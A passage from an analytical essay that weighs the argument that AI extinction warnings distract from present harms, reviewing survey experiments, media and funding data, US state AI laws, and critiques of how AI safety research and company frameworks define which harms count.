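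Meyer (2023) reports in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* that Whittaker, speaking at a Berlin conference that June, saw extinction warnings as an attempt to divert attention from bias, disinformation and phone-scanning software that gets around the encryption of private messages. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms, said the same month that a science-fiction story was distracting people from tractable problems they could start on immediately. Effective altruists should take Raji's argument seriously, because tractability is one of their three tests for choosing a cause.

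The bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) offer another version in *AI and the falling sky*, arguing that extinction makes headlines so easily that people give it disproportionate weight. In a shorter piece, *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, they ask, "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" They think the warnings also draw attention away from other existential risks, including nuclear war and drug-resistant infections, and from possible benefits of AI, such as faster drug discovery. But they still want people to take extinction by AI seriously alongside these concerns. Richards and colleagues similarly worry that the warnings distract from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They reason that institutions have limited attention and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it.

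Some critics say the distraction is deliberate. In a tweet quoted by CJR, a journalism magazine, Bender accused "AI bros" of screaming "Look a monster!" to hide practices such as data theft and heavy energy use. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, published by Tech Policy Press, Jenna Burrell points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the extinction statement soon after suggesting that planned European rules might force his company to leave Europe. Those rules dealt with present concerns such as privacy and policing.

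The timing is suggestive, but whether a company meant to distract people is a separate question from whether it did. Executives have also disagreed about which message suits them. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and that predictions about future AI were speculative. If extinction talk were simply good for business, he would have had little reason to play it down.

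### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate their bills on future AI.
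2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from addressing the harms that AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts people from addressing those harms.

For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would take anything away from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. Executives are prominent in AI policy, as they have been in tobacco and energy policy, where they usually played down the risks. Companies also respond to present embarrassments, as Google did when it withdrew its Gemini image generator after it produced historically inaccurate pictures.

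The paper concludes that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", though it allows for some distraction. For example, people who worry about bias may want developers to clean up training data, while people who worry about extinction may think this would do little good. One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, so it does not come from a neutral party.

Later events have weakened Swoboda and colleagues' evidence about politicians. They cite President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. They also mention that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks in 2024, but the state has since adopted a law on such risks.

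Their reconstruction also treats distraction as something that either happens or doesn't. Its critics and defenders could agree that some distraction happens but disagree about whether it matters, so it helps to ask how much happens.

### How much distraction would matter

One can define a displacement rate as the attention that present harms lose for each unit that extinction risk gains:

displacement rate = attention lost by present harms ÷ attention gained by extinction risk

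Suppose a newspaper runs 60 articles a year on the present harms of AI and 10 on extinction. After a wave of warnings, the number on extinction rises to 30.

- At a rate of 0, it still runs 60 articles on present harms, and the space for the new ones comes from elsewhere.
- At a rate of 0.25, it runs 55.
- At a rate of 1, it runs 40.
- At a rate of −0.25, it runs 65, because readers who worry about one danger from AI want to hear about others.

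The distraction argument fails at zero, and below zero the warnings help the people who complain about them. But a positive rate does not by itself show that the newspaper used its space badly. Suppose each article on present harms does four units of good. At a rate of 0.25, the five lost articles cost 20 units, and the 20 new articles make up for this if each does at least one unit of good. Leaving aside whatever else the newspaper dropped, the change is an improvement whenever

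value of an extinction article > displacement rate × value of a present-harms article

Bender would put the value of attention to extinction risk at zero or less, so for her any attention it takes from present harms is a loss. Price, who thinks even a small chance of extinction demands attention, would value it highly and might welcome the warnings even if all the attention they received came from present harms. The distraction argument therefore cannot replace an argument about how serious the risks are. People who agree on that need only know what share of the attention comes from present harms to decide whether the warnings take too much.

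Attention withdrawn from extinction also does not necessarily go to present harms. Meyer describes how the investor Marc Andreessen agreed with the critics that the extinction camp was unscientific, and then argued against restrictions on AI meant to curb bias or hate speech. He wanted companies to build AI as fast as they could.

A common reply to the distraction argument is that people can worry about two things at once. Price and Connelly call it absurd to assume otherwise, and point out that harms can be connected, since a mental health crisis caused by addictive software would make every other threat harder to deal with. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also want people to discuss both extinction risk and present harms. The reply is good for individuals, whose worry has no fixed total, but weaker for newspapers, foundations and legislatures, which have limited space,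 money or time. Extinction warnings could take no public concern away from present harms but still take a substantial amount of legislative attention, so the effects on opinion and on law each need their own evidence.

### Individual opinion

The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

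Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. The fourth read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. In the first study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second study they asked separately how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. In the third, they asked all three questions.

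The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines, compared with reading none. The adjusted p-values correct for testing 69 hypotheses across the three studies. Researchers conventionally treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
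| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of catastrophe, but not less capable of immediate harm. In the first study both ratings rose, so if the ratings are treated as a rough measure of attention, the displacement rate was about −0.6 (−0.18 ÷ 0.28). In the third study, people in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, though they expected both kinds to have about the same impact.

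The result for impact in the second study is the main exception. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, as Jecker and colleagues would predict, since bias looks small next to the end of humanity. The adjusted p-value was just above the usual threshold for significance. But the effect did not reappear in the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one per category. The figures for that study imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the second study's would be surprising there. The second study's result may have been due to chance, but it is a reason to think the paper's title is a little too definite.

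The experiments provide less evidence about newspapers, funders and legislatures. Participants read for a few minutes and answered straight away, but the alleged distraction builds up over years. They could also give every risk a high rating, while an editor or legislator who makes room for one subject often has to drop another. Even the group that read nothing had lived through the warnings of 2023. If those warnings had already made people care less about present harms, all four groups would have been affected equally, and comparing them would not reveal the effect. The experiments also could not test *Nature*'s complaint about who dominates policy discussions.

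Arvind Narayanan, a critic who expects AI to develop like a normal technology, said after the paper appeared that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the argument had failed both for individual opinions and for the coalitions that influence policy.

### Media and public attention

In June 2023, Meyer wrote that people warning of doomsday "currently command the public A.I. narrative". Critics could reasonably find this frustrating, but coverage of present harms can grow even when extinction gets a large share of attention. If the newspaper in the example went from 60 articles on present harms and 10 on extinction to 80 and 60, the share on present harms would fall from 86% to 57%, even though the newspaper had published 20 more articles about them. Anyone calling this displacement would have to show that the newspaper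 would otherwise have published more than 80 articles on present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues rely here on an AI governance researcher's analysis of data up to late 2023. After the warnings in spring 2023, Google searches for "algorithmic bias" were half a standard deviation higher than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the warnings, and searches for "AI ethics" were one standard deviation higher. Interest in autonomous weapons fell. Several critics gained Twitter followers faster than before, and Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender had sudden jumps during or soon after the warnings.

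ChatGPT increased interest in all AI topics, so the researcher used a statistical model to separate that increase from the effect of extinction talk. In the model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. It was also associated with falls of 0.3 for "copyright" and 0.1 for "AI ethics". Most of the other estimates were indistinguishable from zero.

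The researcher called this weak evidence because the model assumes that no hidden factor drives both kinds of search. The search term "copyright" is also far too broad to represent an AI harm. People may also have looked up Bender to follow her quarrel with people who warn of extinction, and learned nothing about discrimination. The search and follower data are evidence against a collapse of interest in present harms, but they could easily miss a modest decline.

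### Funding

The same analysis covers grants from two foundations that support AI ethics organisations. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for Gebru's institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two, an increase of about two-thirds per year. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but gave no timetable.

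These grants make it implausible that the warnings quickly cut off funding for AI ethics. But they came from only a few donors, who may have been discussing some of them before the warnings. The evidence also doesn't cover funding after 2023.

Much of the money for AI safety would probably never have gone to AI ethics. When Karnofsky made AI a priority in 2016, he said that his funder was unlikely to work on inequality or employment. Money that such a donor moves into AI safety may come from malaria nets or farm animal welfare, so AI ethics could lose almost nothing while other causes lose a great deal. But AI safety does compete with AI ethics for researchers who could work in either field, because a person who takes a safety job cannot spend the same hours studying discrimination.

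### Law

Critics care most about regulation. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American, Hanna and Bender ask for regulation based on research into real harms, such as wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography. Early evidence on whether extinction warnings distract regulators is mixed. Biden's order dealt with both kinds of risk, and Narayanan regards it as an example of the safety and ethics camps helping each other despite their reluctance to cooperate. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers replied that existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms. Civil society groups were not satisfied and, in a statement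 published by the AI Now Institute, asked governments to begin by enforcing existing laws.

Since then, several American states have passed laws on extreme risks from "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the first two. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

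In May 2024 Colorado became the first state with a comprehensive AI law, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes. The law required developers, and the businesses using their systems, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination by systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education or health care. Legislators tried and failed to amend the law in 2025, and they postponed its start from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026 the governor, Jared Polis, signed SB 26-189, which replaced the law before it took effect.

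The privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* reports that the state's replacement law drops the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, along with requirements for risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. Companies must still tell people when an automated system has contributed to an important decision about them, and people who get an unfavourable decision can correct wrong personal data. Lawyers disagree about how much Colorado has given up. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that the new law does not gut the old protections. The new law covers more financial and healthcare organisations, and companies cannot use contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims, which may push them to adopt some of the safeguards it no longer requires.

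Legislators in three large states adopted rules about catastrophe, while those in Colorado removed the central duty from the country's most ambitious law on discrimination. This appears to fit the distraction argument, but these were different legislatures, and the time New York's senators spend on frontier AI takes none from Colorado's. Colorado also passed its original law a year after the extinction statement, when, according to the argument, the warnings should already have been crowding out such bills.

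The repeal also has more direct explanations, none of which involves extinction. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, says the rewrite followed criticism that the original duties would stifle innovation. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* adds a Trump administration executive order against state AI laws and a federal lawsuit, after which the attorney general said he would not enforce the old law that summer. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both versions, told CBS News that the first had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps a little ahead of his time.

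The two kinds of law also face different opponents. A frontier law applies to a handful of very large developers, while Colorado's applies to employers, insurers, banks and hospitals that use automated systems. Business opposition has continued since the repeal. In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a federation that says it represents more than three million businesses, asked for companies to have at least twelve more months to comply with the weaker law's rules (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules the same month.

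California is a useful check because it dealt with both subjects. It adopted SB 53, which covers frontier models, and finalised privacy regulations on automated decisions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that these regulations start on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's new law. Work on one subject evidently did not prevent work on the other, although California might have adopted stricter privacy rules if nobody had been worried about frontier models.

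A subtler kind of displacement is still possible, in which companies accept light rules about remote dangers and then cite them as proof that AI is already regulated. Researchers would need evidence from inside legislatures to detect this, because comparing which bills passed cannot reveal it. Such evidence might show that sponsors dropped a discrimination bill to make room for one on frontier AI, or that lobbyists offered to support one bill in exchange for weakening the other.

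Newsom vetoed California's 2024 frontier bill partly because he feared it would burden companies and hinder innovation, and critics made much the same objection to Colorado's original law. The frontier-model law that California then passed and the rules on automated decisions that Colorado kept mostly require companies to disclose information. Business opposition is a simpler explanation for both outcomes than competition between preventing extinction and addressing present harms.

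## Whose safety, and which harms count

In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published an article in *Science* called "AI safety on whose terms?" According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), they argued that the prevailing technical research could not settle how to hold AI companies accountable or how to govern what they build. Lazar, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, calls their alternative "sociotechnical" safety, which means studying an AI system's risks together with the social systems it belongs to. After a workshop that Lazar helped to organise, Stanford Ethics in Society reported his view that goals like safety need both deep technical work and an equally robust understanding of incentives and power.

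On the sociotechnical view, harm comes from institutions and from how people use a model, as well as from the model itself. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a health algorithm referred Black patients for extra care less often than equally sick white patients. The algorithm predicted how much patients would cost, and the health system had been spending less on Black patients. Hospitals used predicted cost as a measure of need, so even accurate predictions could do harm, and an engineer who tested only for accuracy would have missed the problem.

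American policymakers have used both narrow and wide definitions of safety. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Blueprint treated discrimination as a safety matter, while SB 1047 dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could be safe under either definition and unsafe under the other. Wang also recalls that Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asked at the 2023 British AI summit about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes: "is that not existential for her?"

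Harris measured severity by what happens to each victim, while safety researchers usually measure it by how many people a harm affects and whether humanity could recover. Critics and defenders often misunderstand each other because they can use "severe" in either sense.

Some critics go further than Lazar and Nelson. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI safety researchers say that they protect humanity as a whole.
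2. In practice they treat only a few dangers as safety problems, mainly weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
3. They leave out harms that fall mostly on marginalised groups, such as discrimination.
4. They draw the line there because of who suffers, and not because these harms are less severe.
5. Therefore the "humanity" they protect is only part of humanity.

Someone could agree that safety researchers leave out discrimination but reject the argument's fourth premise, that they do so because of who suffers from it. Without that premise, the argument shows only that the field covers less than its name suggests.

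### Wynter's "Man"

The idea behind the fourth premise comes from the Jamaican writer and philosopher Sylvia Wynter, whose 2003 essay "Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom" is about how the West came to define the human. Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro apply her idea to AI in *Whose Safety?*. In their account of Wynter, Christian societies defined people through contrasts such as mortal and immortal, which secular Western thinkers replaced with a contrast between human and subhuman. These thinkers took the rational, well-off white man as the model of a human being and placed Black and Indigenous peoples below him, which served to justify slavery and colonial rule.

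Wynter calls this model "Man" and says that the West "overrepresents" him by treating his well-being as that of the whole species. Silva and Oduro think AI safety does the same in how it sets its scope. In their view, people who decide what counts as safety also decide whose injuries are a catastrophe and whose are merely "bias". They connect this to Gebru and Torres's claim that the field has eugenic ancestry.

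Asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, answered that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that digital intelligence replacing people was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Silva and Oduro, who cite both remarks, reply that anti-Blackness has itself been catastrophic, because it reorganised land, labour and knowledge around the world to benefit a small elite.

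That is a strong reply to anyone who thinks racism is a minor problem, though it is weaker as an argument about particular AI systems. Slavery was a catastrophe, but it doesn't follow that every discriminatory algorithm is one. Silva and Oduro would need to show how much such systems add to the larger harm.

A similar worry applies to the phrase "human values". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values. Researchers usually substitute preferences. People compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people choose. Smart and colleagues criticize current methods for treating these preferences as uniform and fixed. Suppose nine of ten raters find a sentence in African American English rude, while the tenth, who speaks it, finds it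 ordinary. A model trained on their pooled choices will learn to avoid such sentences, and its developers may report that it is better aligned with human values.

### Counting the papers

Silva and Oduro tested their reading of Wynter on 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three language processing and three ethics. The ethics conferences supplied only 2.5% of the papers. Before reporting results, they set out what they expected and which findings would contradict their expectations, such as research on race rising alongside safety research at the technical conferences.

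A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into ethics, safety, reliability and general machine learning, placing 8,374 in ethics or safety. A second model from the same family then read those more closely and dropped the papers for which ethics or safety was a side issue, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. It also recorded the methods, evidence and harms that each abstract mentioned.

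Safety papers rose from 0.5% of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers, which made up 6.0%. The table compares the two groups over the whole period.

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Mention race | 8 papers (0.4%) | 442 papers (10.5%) |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 | 77 papers (1.8%) |
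| Use automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Use audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Of the eight safety papers that mention race, six mention it only as an attribute in a dataset. Ethics researchers do much better, but fewer than one in fifty of their abstracts names a Black community. Silva and Oduro don't present AI ethics as a model, and they point out that other scholars have used Wynter's work to criticize it too.

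Safety research does not appear to have displaced research on race. Ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, or from about 0.24% to 0.34% of all accepted papers. But these papers stayed concentrated in the small ethics conferences, where safety researchers seldom publish.

Silva and Oduro checked the labels by having a model from another developer repeat the labelling on samples. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.91 for whether an abstract names Black communities and 0.70 for whether it mentions harm to people. For whether ethics or safety was central enough to keep the paper, kappa was only 0.46, though a measure less affected by lopsided categories gave 0.79. One of the two authors then judged 131 labels on which the models disagreed, and agreed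 with the study's label in 96 cases. Nobody checked the labels on which the models agreed, so mistakes made by both could have gone unnoticed.

The labels are therefore reasonably consistent. The larger problem is how Silva and Oduro defined the categories. They took their definition of safety from companies' safety frameworks and the field's research agendas, and it covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. When they compared their labels with those in *Mind the Gap!*, a study of which researchers write together, only 27% of the papers labelled safety there met their definition. They classed most of the others as reliability or general machine learning.

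They also told the models to classify papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem for advanced models. They admit that this makes the finding that race research counts as ethics "partly true by construction". As a safeguard, they offer three measures that they say do not depend on the categories. One of these, how often safety papers discuss race, does depend on them, because the scheme has already moved most papers on racial bias out of the safety group.

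The gap between 11% and 78% has the same weakness. The models could not count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people, so they would have recorded an abstract about preventing human extinction as mentioning no such harm. Ethics papers, by contrast, qualified as such because they dealt with harm to people and groups.

Some of the evidence is harder to explain away. The safety category included 91 papers that evaluate how harmful or trustworthy models are. None gave race a substantial role, even though the topic's definition mentions biased and unfair outputs. Silva and Oduro also found papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These papers framed the harm as a matter of ethics, although safety measures had caused it.

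### Severity or identity

Silva and Oduro conclude that whether a harm is treated as catastrophe or as bias depends on who is harmed rather than how severe the harm is. Testing this would require comparing harms of similar severity to different groups. Their models included which communities an abstract named but not how severe the harm was, so they cannot distinguish the two explanations with these data.

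Identity seems an incomplete explanation given other figures in the study. The study's borrowed definition of safety also excludes most work on privacy (949 papers), copyright and consent (190) and misinformation (187). Rich white people suffer these harms too. If safety researchers included whatever threatened "Man", they would probably include at least some of these subjects.

But severity doesn't explain what safety researchers publish either. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers mainly addressed the catastrophic risks that motivate the field: 14 on scheming and deception, 11 on testing for dangerous capabilities, two on controlling untrusted models and one on biological risk. This is probably an undercount, because the study excluded workshops, preprints and company reports and gave each paper only one main topic. Work on a model's internals meant to help detect deception, for example,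 could count only as interpretability.

Research methods may explain both gaps. Nearly all the safety papers score models with automated metrics, which take little effort and make results easy to compare. It is much harder to find out how employers use a ranking of job applicants, or whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers who want to publish at a machine-learning conference have reason to avoid both questions, regardless of who would be harmed.

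This explanation is less damning than Silva and Oduro's, but it doesn't excuse the field. Of the 77 papers that name Black communities, 21% use data from participants and 19% use evidence from deployed systems. A field that rarely accepts such evidence will overlook the harms it reveals, even unintentionally. Wynter's followers would add that Western thinkers have long discredited Black and Indigenous ways of knowing, so their critique is partly aimed at narrow ideas of rigour.

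### What makes a company act

The policies of AI companies give Silva and Oduro better evidence of exclusion. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. The first appeared in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published by March 2025. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lawmakers now use these frameworks as a source and reference point. Companies thus helped write the definition of safety that lawmakers adopted, which raises the question of who should decide which risks are acceptable.

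Under most of the frameworks, a company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards if a model crosses a set threshold. Silva and Oduro report that the frameworks converge on three subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; and loss of control. A developer would therefore have to act if its model could help a novice make a nerve agent, but most frameworks have no comparable threshold for a model that systematically ranks Black job applicants or tenants below others.

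They identify two exceptions, Nvidia and Cohere. Nvidia's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) lists "at-scale discrimination" as one of four hazards of frontier models, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and manipulation. Silva and Oduro say that discrimination triggers mandatory review by an independent ethics committee, but the review depends on the model's general risk class. Any model that has a wide variety of undefined capabilities, or that acts without a user's approval, goes to such a committee, whether or not anyone has found that it discriminates. Nvidia also says it is not currently developing frontier models.

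Nvidia scores each hazard from 1 to 64 with this formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency can score up to 4, and each of the other factors up to 2. A hazard that strikes instantly scores 2 for speed of onset, while one that builds up gradually scores 0.5. A gradual harm can therefore score at most 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (2 + 2) = 40, even if it is permanent and as frequent as possible. The same harm could score 64 if it were sudden. Discrimination often accumulates one rejected applicant at a time, so the formula can rank it below sudden harms even after the company has listed it as a hazard. The formula also has no separate term for how many people a hazard affects.

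Cohere (2025), which sells AI to businesses, gives discrimination more weight in its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework. The framework considers harm from ordinary use as well as malicious use. In one example, a model summarises CVs for hiring managers, and Cohere rates both the likelihood and the severity of a discriminatory outcome as high. It rates the likelihood of someone using its models to write malware as low, because its business customers usually restrict what their staff can do. It also treats excessive caution as a possible harm, for example when a model refuses to summarise non-English CVs more often than English ones.

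Commercial interest probably explains some of this. When Cohere announced the framework in February 2025, it said it was focused on practical problems that businesses and governments face today, not on "speculative risks". Its customers can break the law by discriminating, so they want a supplier that takes the problem seriously. Cohere's example also shows that a company can choose to cover discrimination in a safety framework. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a sample framework that likewise covers risks to fundamental rights and society as well as to public safety.

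A company that omits bias from its framework may still test for it under another policy. But California and New York now require large developers to publish these frameworks, and a harm left out of them can easily escape the scrutiny that those laws were meant to create.

### A division of labour

Safety researchers can answer that nobody studies everything, and that a cancer researcher who never mentions malaria may still think it important. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda about existential risk, acknowledges that it neglects many other safety and social issues. It doesn't argue that existential safety is an overriding ethical priority, and it expresses hope for collaboration with people who work on present-day safety and ethics.

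Specialization is a good answer to the accusation of contempt, since someone's choice of specialism is weak evidence of how they value other people's suffering. It works less well for institutions that claim a broader remit. People may well expect an AI safety law to protect them from unsafe AI in general, whereas nobody expects a cancer institute to look after a country's health. The answer also fails when safety measures cause harm. Researchers who build a toxicity filter cannot leave it entirely to another field to find out whether the filter silences Black users.

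Tegmark's point that extinction would kill everyone is also partly right. Somebody who cared only about Black people would still want to prevent human extinction, so concern about it is poor evidence of caring only about wealthy white people. But his point doesn't settle how to divide money or attention, because almost any problem ceases to matter once everyone is dead. The right division also depends on how likely extinction is and how far extra work would reduce the danger. Unlike extinction, lesser catastrophes such as a pandemic or a long power failure are usually worse for people with less money and poorer medical care.

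Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, question whether the "worst case" is universal. They argue that people's idea of it depends on their idea of intelligence, which differs between, for example, followers of African Ubuntu thought and American AI developers. The worst case they consider more realistic is a world in which rich countries and companies write the rules, and people in the global South have no say in how those rules describe their rights and needs. This is a useful correction to lists of catastrophes drawn up in California and London, but the death of everyone seems to be a bad outcome in any culture.

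Another reply is that critics have mistaken a prominent part of AI safety for the whole. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, found by searching two large databases and following up influential work. Of the eight types of risk they identified, the most common was noise and outliers, where a system fails because its data are messy or unusual. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included the few papers about existential risk. They see most of the research as continuing ordinary safety engineering, like work on aircraft or power stations. They worry that equating safety with extinction drives away researchers who doubt the forecasts and creates resistance to safety measures in general.

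Their review is good evidence against the claim that AI safety researchers think only about extinction, but it does little to answer Silva and Oduro. Research that helps a classifier cope with noisy images can make it safer in one sense without examining whom it harms. None of the eight types is discrimination, although privacy violations appear under two of them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers about very specific applications, which may have removed studies of hiring, policing or medicine.

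The two reviews reach different conclusions partly because they cover different literatures. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count work on robustness as safety, while Silva and Oduro put much of it into a separate reliability category. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also ended their search in November 2023, just before safety papers at the ten conferences rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. They left out online forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion about existential risk takes place. Both reviews still found few papers directly about catastrophe and many about the technical behaviour of models.

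### Whether all harm reduction is safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They compare this definition with two narrower ones they find in use. One limits the field to catastrophic harms from future systems, and the other limits it to the methods of safety engineering.

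They ask which definition of AI safety would be best, and use two tests. A good definition should explain why the research that everyone already calls AI safety belongs together, and using it should help reduce harm. They think the catastrophic definition fails the first test because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training text. The engineering definition fails because it excludes philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power, which have been central to the field.

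Algorithmic discrimination, such as a hiring model that ranks Black applicants below equally qualified white ones, is a good test case for the three definitions. The table shows how research on it would be classified under each.

| Research | Any harm | Catastrophic harm | Engineering methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring and correcting the gap in rankings | Safety | Not safety | Safety |
| Interviewing managers and rejected applicants to find out how the rankings do harm | Safety | Not safety | Doubtful |
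| Working out what the company owes the people it rejected | Not safety | Not safety | Not safety |

Even the widest definition excludes the last project, because compensation is justice for harm that has already happened. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also leave out much work on power and legitimacy, such as whether an employer should be allowed to rank people by machine at all. They add that safety research usually assumes that an outcome is harmful and that somebody can measure it, and Wynter's readers want to question both assumptions. Calling discrimination a safety problem would therefore meet only part of the demand.

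Their argument that the wide definition would reduce more harm depends on an idealised comparison. They imagine a community that chooses projects purely by how much harm each is likely to prevent, and compare it with communities that work only on catastrophes or only on engineering. The first community does better almost by definition. Real funders and researchers can't compare projects that well, and a specialised field helps people with the same expertise find and check each other's work. A funder could also divide its money sensibly between discrimination and catastrophe without calling both safety.

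Safety researchers may fear that a wider field would neglect catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect that it does not. People who think extinction is a serious possibility will probably disagree. The definition doesn't settle that disagreement, but under it both sides would have to argue about the size of the harms and the chances of preventing them.

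Harding and Kirk-Giannini also warn that the catastrophic definition lets companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. A company could abuse a wide definition in the same way, by publicising its work on biased CV summaries as its safety programme while doing nothing about models that can break into networks.

Silva and Oduro worry that readers will take their findings as a reason to absorb research on race into AI safety without changing how the field works. Safety researchers might then add a racial-bias benchmark to their automated tests without asking Black people what it should measure.

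## Doing the most good within unjust institutions

Long before most effective altruists worried about AI, they compared harms by their size and by the chance of preventing them. Critical theorists object to this method. Their institutional critique is that effective altruists relieve suffering within unjust institutions when they ought to help change those institutions. Some add that nobody can work out how to do "the most good" from the detached standpoint that effective altruists try to take. Both objections date from when the movement dealt mostly with poverty and farm animals.

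### Srinivasan on *Doing Good Better*

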